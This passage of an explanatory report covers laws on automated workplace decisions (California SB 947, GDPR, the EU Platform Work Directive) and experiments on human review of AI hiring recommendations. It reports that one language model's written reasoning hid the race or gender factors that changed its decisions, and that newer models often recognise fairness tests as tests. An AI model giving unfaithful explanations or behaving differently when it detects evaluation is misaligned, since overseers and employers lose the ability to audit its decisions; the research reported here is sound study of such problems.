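California has taken the opposite approach, with rules for employees that probably leave out most platform workers. Its legislature first passed *SB 7* (2025), which would have required employers to notify workers in advance about automated systems that might affect them and to keep a list of every system in use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part to its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*.

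The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower version, SB 947, in February 2026. Newsom signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use it if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Employers must also give the employee a written notice with the decision, and the employee can request a description of the data about them that the system used.

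The reviewer may check the result against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a man because he was away from his station for 90 minutes in a week. A manager could confirm the 90 minutes in the log and sign the form without asking him why he was away. If he had been giving first aid to a colleague, the dismissal would be unfair even though the log was correct. A careful reviewer might call the record "incomplete", but the law does not oblige anyone to speak to the worker.

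The employer judges whether it has to send the notice. SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer could decide that the software was one factor among several and send nothing, much as employers in New York City can decide that their tools need no audit. In a case over these duties, once somebody shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the California law requires the employer to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But a dismissed employee who has received no notice may never find out that the employer used one.

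Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill covered "deactivation" as well as dismissal. The duties in the final law refer only to employees, discipline and termination. App-based drivers in California are generally independent contractors under a measure that voters approved in 2020, so the law will probably not help a driver who loses an Uber account.

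| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Anyone subject to the decision | People who work through platforms, including the self-employed | Employees |
| What is measured? | Whether a person really took part | Whether a person decided and gave reasons, and how the system affects workers | Whether a person corroborated the software's output |
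| Over which decisions? | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Those that software takes or supports | Discipline and dismissal |
| Against what threshold? | "Meaningful" involvement | Reasons by the day a suspension starts; reply to a review request in two weeks | None for how thorough the check must be |
| Who is responsible? | The company that controls the data | The platform | The employer |
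| What follows a failure? | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher; compensation | Correction or compensation, plus national penalties | $500 per violation; court orders |

None of the three sets a statistical limit. Labour unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A $500 penalty is small for a large employer, which would probably worry more about the cost of a lawsuit.

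### How employees judge an AI evaluation

Software also rates people in ordinary offices. The insurer MetLife has used AI to give its customer service staff feedback during calls, and Intuit's system marked down D.K. because it misheard her accent. *Employees’ Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation* (Nguyen and Connolly, 2025) examines what makes employees trust such ratings.

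The survey ran between October 2023 and February 2024 and received 345 responses, of which 291 were complete enough to use. Of these, 140 came from six Asian countries and 151 from twelve countries that the researchers classed as Western. Respondents rated statements about the fairness of results, of procedures and of the information an employer gives. These three kinds of fairness are part of the organisational justice theory that Robert and colleagues applied to AI. Respondents also rated statements about their trust in the AI, the managers and the organisation. A statistical model then estimated how closely each kind of fairness was associated with trust.

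Some of the three kinds of fairness mattered more for trust than others, and the pattern differed between the two samples. Men and women formed trust differently in the Asian sample but not in the Western one. So an employer that publishes good results for each group may still fail to gain the trust of staff who care more about the procedure or the explanation.

The survey is weak evidence about fairness in practice. The researchers recruited people through social media and their own contacts, almost half were aged 21 to 30, and more than 92% had been to college. Many statements were hypothetical, such as "The outcomes of using AI to evaluate performance would be fair", so the answers may reflect expectations rather than experience. Participants also rated fairness and trust in the same questionnaire, and a person who already likes AI may rate both highly.

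The message that Glovo's system sent to Sebastian Galassi suggests that respectful treatment applies even when software does the evaluating. Companies write such messages and decide when software may send them, and recipients can tell whether anyone took care. Nguyen and Connolly left out respectful treatment because they thought it did not apply in these cases.

### Individual mistakes and group patterns

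Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly half of those workers, or roughly one respondent in seven, were later cleared. A bias audit would miss these mistakes if they fell equally on every group, but a driver who can see the evidence and respond to it has a chance of correcting them. Audits could also miss unfair treatment of strikers, who are not a category in any of New York City's audits.

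An individual's right to reasons and a review can fail to reveal discrimination against a group. Suppose a ride-hailing platform closes drivers' accounts when their ratings fall below 4.6, and some passengers give lower ratings to drivers from one ethnic group. Of the 1,000 drivers in that group, 60 lose their accounts, compared with 30 of 1,000 other drivers. Each of the 60 receives accurate reasons and a proper review by a person, who confirms that the rating is low. But a reviewer who sees only one driver's file cannot tell that the rule closes accounts in that group at twice the rate.

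The four-fifths rule would also miss this if the platform compared the shares of drivers who kept their accounts, because 94% divided by 97% is 0.97. The z-test would detect it, with a z of about 3.2. An evaluation of a dismissal system should therefore compare dismissal rates and test whether any difference could be due to chance.

Workers' representatives are well placed to assemble the 90 cases. They can ask members for their data, compare the reasons the platform gave and survey those willing to disclose their ethnicity. The platform may not use its management software to infer ethnicity. Representatives can also take on a case that would cost one driver far more than he could win. Unions brought the Deliveroo case, the ADCU supported the Amsterdam drivers, and a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed the complaints that led to Uber's €825 million fine.

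This depends on workers having a representative, and many platform workers have never met a colleague or elected one to represent them. The directive requires platforms to provide a private channel for workers to contact each other and their representatives. Larger platforms must also pay for an expert to help their employees' representatives understand the system. However, a union may have its own priorities, and full-time riders could accept a booking system that disadvantages people who can work only a few evenings. The ADCU predicted that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it.

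### Trade secrets and the cost of review

Uber argued in Amsterdam that explaining its fraud checks would help drivers evade them and competitors copy them. The first concern has some merit, because if a platform announces that it flags detours longer than 20%, some drivers will keep theirs just under that limit. The second is less convincing when the platform discloses only a list of factors and rough weights, because a competitor would need much more than that to rebuild the software.

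The court held that Uber and Ola could protect their trade secrets but could not withhold all information when they could disclose part of it without revealing those secrets. A driver accused of fraud mostly needs to know which trips looked suspicious and why, and a company can explain that without disclosing the exact threshold. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The Platform Work Directive also lets national courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence.

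Cost is a more serious objection for small employers than for large platforms. If a platform suspends 10,000 people a year and a proper review takes half an hour at €40 an hour, the reviews would cost €200,000 a year, a small amount for a company of Uber's size. A delivery firm with 50 riders would have few suspensions to review, but it would still need to write disclosures, evaluate its software and train someone with the authority to overrule it.

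If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the platform will want to suspend him at once, but the directive requires a human to make even that decision. A platform can keep staff on duty around the clock to do so, as many already do for emergencies. A low rating that has built up over months is not as urgent, and waiting a day for a person to read the file does the platform very little harm.

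## Experiments on human review of AI hiring recommendations

Colorado's 2026 act, the EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive all rely on people to catch unfair results from software. Workday similarly says in court that recruiters decide whom to reject. Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices an unfair recommendation and overrules it. In most experiments, people choosing among job applicants did not do this reliably, although recruiters in Denmark did rather better.

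### Is there bias to catch?

Some newer hiring tools use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read résumés. Researchers usually test these models by submitting the same résumé under different names and checking whether the model's answer changes.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that bias in models' hiring decisions depended on what else was in the request. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, which is made by Marks's employer, Anthropic. Each model received a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and decided whether to interview the applicant. With a plain request, interview rates for Black and White applicants barely differed. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's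 name, its location and a description of its culture, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Text from Meta's careers page produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the commercial models. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference to the gaps.

A reviewer could not have found this bias by reading the models' explanations. The researchers looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and found neither acknowledged as a factor in its written reasoning.

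Some of the models also favoured applicants who belonged to a Howard or Morehouse alumni group. Both are historically Black colleges. Derek Mobley, who went to Morehouse, suspects Workday's software of doing the opposite. The result isn't evidence against him, because the systems were different, but it supports his point that software can infer an applicant's race from their college.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations than changing the instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers found the direction $u$ in which these vectors differed on average between, for example, Black and White applicants, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along it. They then replaced each vector $v$ with

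$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

which puts every applicant at the midpoint in that direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Gaps fell below 2.5 points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial model usually does not have.

Tests from 2026 found smaller gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 points more often. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but it tested only one model from the older generation.

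In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 56%, with a Black–White gap of 0.2 points. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they found for names. In November, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also reported little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but found that the order of two résumés could change which one a model preferred.

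| | Models | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models | Interview rates, with company details added | Gaps of up to 12 points, favouring Black applicants and women |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models released from May 2023 to April 2026 | Callback rates | From 2.12 points in favour of White applicants (the 2023 model) to 3.01 in favour of Black applicants (a 2024 model) |
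| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | Ratings, shortlisting and rankings | No significant gap after correction |
| Roy and colleagues | Four language models | Six formats, including scores and rankings | Little or no gap by name |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short, fixed requests, while the large gaps in 2025 appeared only after the researchers added an employer's details. Newer models may be fairer, or they may not have been tested under the conditions that produced the gaps. They can also recognise simple tests. They described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when candidates were identical apart from their names, but 2% of the time when the résumés varied in quality. An employer would therefore do better to test the tool with its own job descriptions and settings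 than to rely on a published score.

Favouring Black applicants because of their race is still disparate treatment under American law. A name test cannot detect the kind of disparity researchers found in pymetrics' games, where some groups did worse even though the software never received applicants' race.

### The University of Washington experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. Its lead author is Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington, not the Christo Wilson who audited pymetrics. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and got usable data from 528.

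Each participant screened candidates for four vacancies. For each vacancy, they read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The researchers gave these four candidates work histories of similar quality, and signalled race through names and membership of groups such as a Black student union. They made the fifth candidate unqualified to check whether participants were paying attention.

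Participants filled the first vacancy without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was even-handed for one vacancy, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. The severely biased version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

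Anyone who ignored the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how often White candidates were the majority.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25% | 23% |
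| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favoured the others | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations when its bias was moderate, but participants resisted the recommendations a little when the bias was severe. In three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and either no AI or even-handed AI, the shift in choices was not statistically significant.

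The 90% figure is how often participants chose a White majority, which still included one person from the other group. Selection rates were therefore about 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allowed was 0.5. Without AI, the ratio was about 1.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among those who rated its advice as poor, severe bias against White candidates still cut the chance that they chose a White majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. People who called the advice unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as White men in well-paid jobs, but their choices shifted by about 49 percentage points when it contradicted the stereotype. They may have watched only for the kind of bias they expected. The researchers treat these results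 as exploratory.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it after. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures of high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first moved choices by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from a reminder that race was relevant, and the experiment is only weak evidence for buying bias training.

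The researchers randomly assigned which bias each participant saw, so the recommendations very probably caused the shift. It is less clear how far the result applies to real recruiters. The participants had no stake in who got the job. The candidates were also about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing someone worse. A recruiter who can see that a rejected applicant is better might be less likely to follow it. Participants saw each level of bias on only one vacancy, which is hardly enough to notice a pattern. The researchers studied only male candidates, and they dropped about a third of the completed tasks, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the AI's recommendation rates.

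### Professionals who had been warned

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

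Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one. Working alone, participants favoured women. The discriminatory model led them to favour men instead, while the gender gap disappeared with the fair model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

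These professionals followed the AI's advice much less often than the participants in the University of Washington experiment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But their choices were still unfair, because Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

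The researchers also interviewed a few participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

### What British employers called human involvement

UK data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says this means handling data in ways people reasonably expect and avoiding unjustified adverse effects on them. It also notes that employers are responsible for the tools they use, even if another company built them. The fairness principle is about as general as those in the ethics guidelines, but it binds particular organisations, and a regulator can fine them for breaking it. The principle sets no impact ratio, so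 the ICO uses guidance and audits to specify what it requires.

The ICO published its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools in November 2024, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants by protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers.

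Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. One employer used a chat-based assessment that marked each candidate green, amber or red. Officially, the colour did not decide who got an interview. But the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates marked red, so nobody could tell whether a red mark was in practice a rejection. The ICO also found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the results for accuracy or bias.

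The ICO also expects employers to involve humans consistently in decisions about all applicants at the same stage of hiring. If software scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 100 applications, the software has rejected the other 900 people without human review.

UK employers may still automate such decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this easier, as Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026) explains. But employers must tell candidates about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer that wrongly believes a recruiter made the decision is unlikely to offer these safeguards.

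The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them, so the report cannot show how common the problem is. The volunteers were probably more careful than the average employer. Many asked vendors about bias testing, ran trials or monitored results, and they typically offered disabled candidates an alternative such as a phone interview. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the report as a warning that enforcement may follow.

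### Recruiters without AI

People discriminate without software too. In a 2004 American experiment that Gao and colleagues used as a model, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points at large companies. Discrimination also varies between jobs. According to *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), women received more callbacks than men in female-dominated occupations in Australia, and the gap between Black and White applicants can widen when both have better credentials.

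Comparing these gaps with the models' gaps in percentage points can mislead, because the same gap gives a different impact ratio when selection rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, callback rates of roughly 6.5% and 9.7% differed by 3.2 points, an impact ratio of 0.67. If a model shortlisted 56% of one group and 59.2% of another, the gap would also be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be 0.95.

Comparing different processes in the same workplace works better. Kaya and Bogers (2026) did so in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, they have first been shown a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they may skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divides the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the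 share of men whom they contacted.

| Process | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Contacting the AI's top recommendations automatically (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched for themselves | 0.85 |

When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they contacted from it and 0.88 for those they found afterwards. The recruiters improved on the AI here, even though the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. This may be because they viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and could look for candidates the AI had missed, rather than only approving or rejecting its suggestions.

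The advantage of the combined process over recruiters alone is small and may not come from the AI. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from those where they didn't. The measure also does not adjust for how well the women and men in the database suited each job, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired.

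### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the authority to change the result, but that authority is clearly not enough. Participants in the University of Washington experiment had complete authority and mostly followed the AI. Overruling a recommendation can also make hiring worse. Roy and colleagues cite research that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter job tenure among the people hired. The European professionals' request for guidance on when to overrule the software therefore seems reasonable, although their experiment did not test whether guidance helps.

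The evidence about time is indirect. Wilson and colleagues gave all participants four minutes, so they could not test the effect of a longer review. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted were more evenly balanced than those they only viewed. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratios were 0.81 for contacted candidates and 0.69 for viewed ones. Kaya and Bogers attribute the difference to closer scrutiny. That is plausible, but the time recruiters spent on each candidate was not randomly assigned, so something else could explain it.

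Reviewers also need information beyond the score. An explanation written by the same model is a poor source, because Claude's reasoning left out the factor that had changed its decisions. The European professionals saw how much weight the AI gave to gender and nationality and still followed it. A reviewer should at least have the original application, and somebody should also look at results by group, which a single application cannot show.

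These studies did not directly test whether reviewers should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, but the Danish recruiters had their best ratio after looking at the AI's list.

Employers should record how often reviewers disagree with the software, in which direction and for which groups. The ICO's traffic-light case shows why, but a low rate of disagreement may only mean that the software is usually right. Employers could test this by planting errors. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted disparities of known size into some rankings to check that their statistics would detect them. An employer could similarly mark a few strong fictitious applications as red and see whether reviewers overturn the rating, though none of these studies tried this in a real hiring department.

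Reviewers who often disagree with the software can still make the results less fair. Suppose software recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 1. A reviewer then changes 20 of the 200 recommendations, removing ten women and adding ten men. The final list has 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67. To catch this, the employer has to test the final decisions, and preferably compare them with what the software and the recruiters would each have decided alone. Some employers told the ICO that they had dashboards for monitoring bias, but a dashboard that covered only the software's recommendations would still show a ratio of 1.
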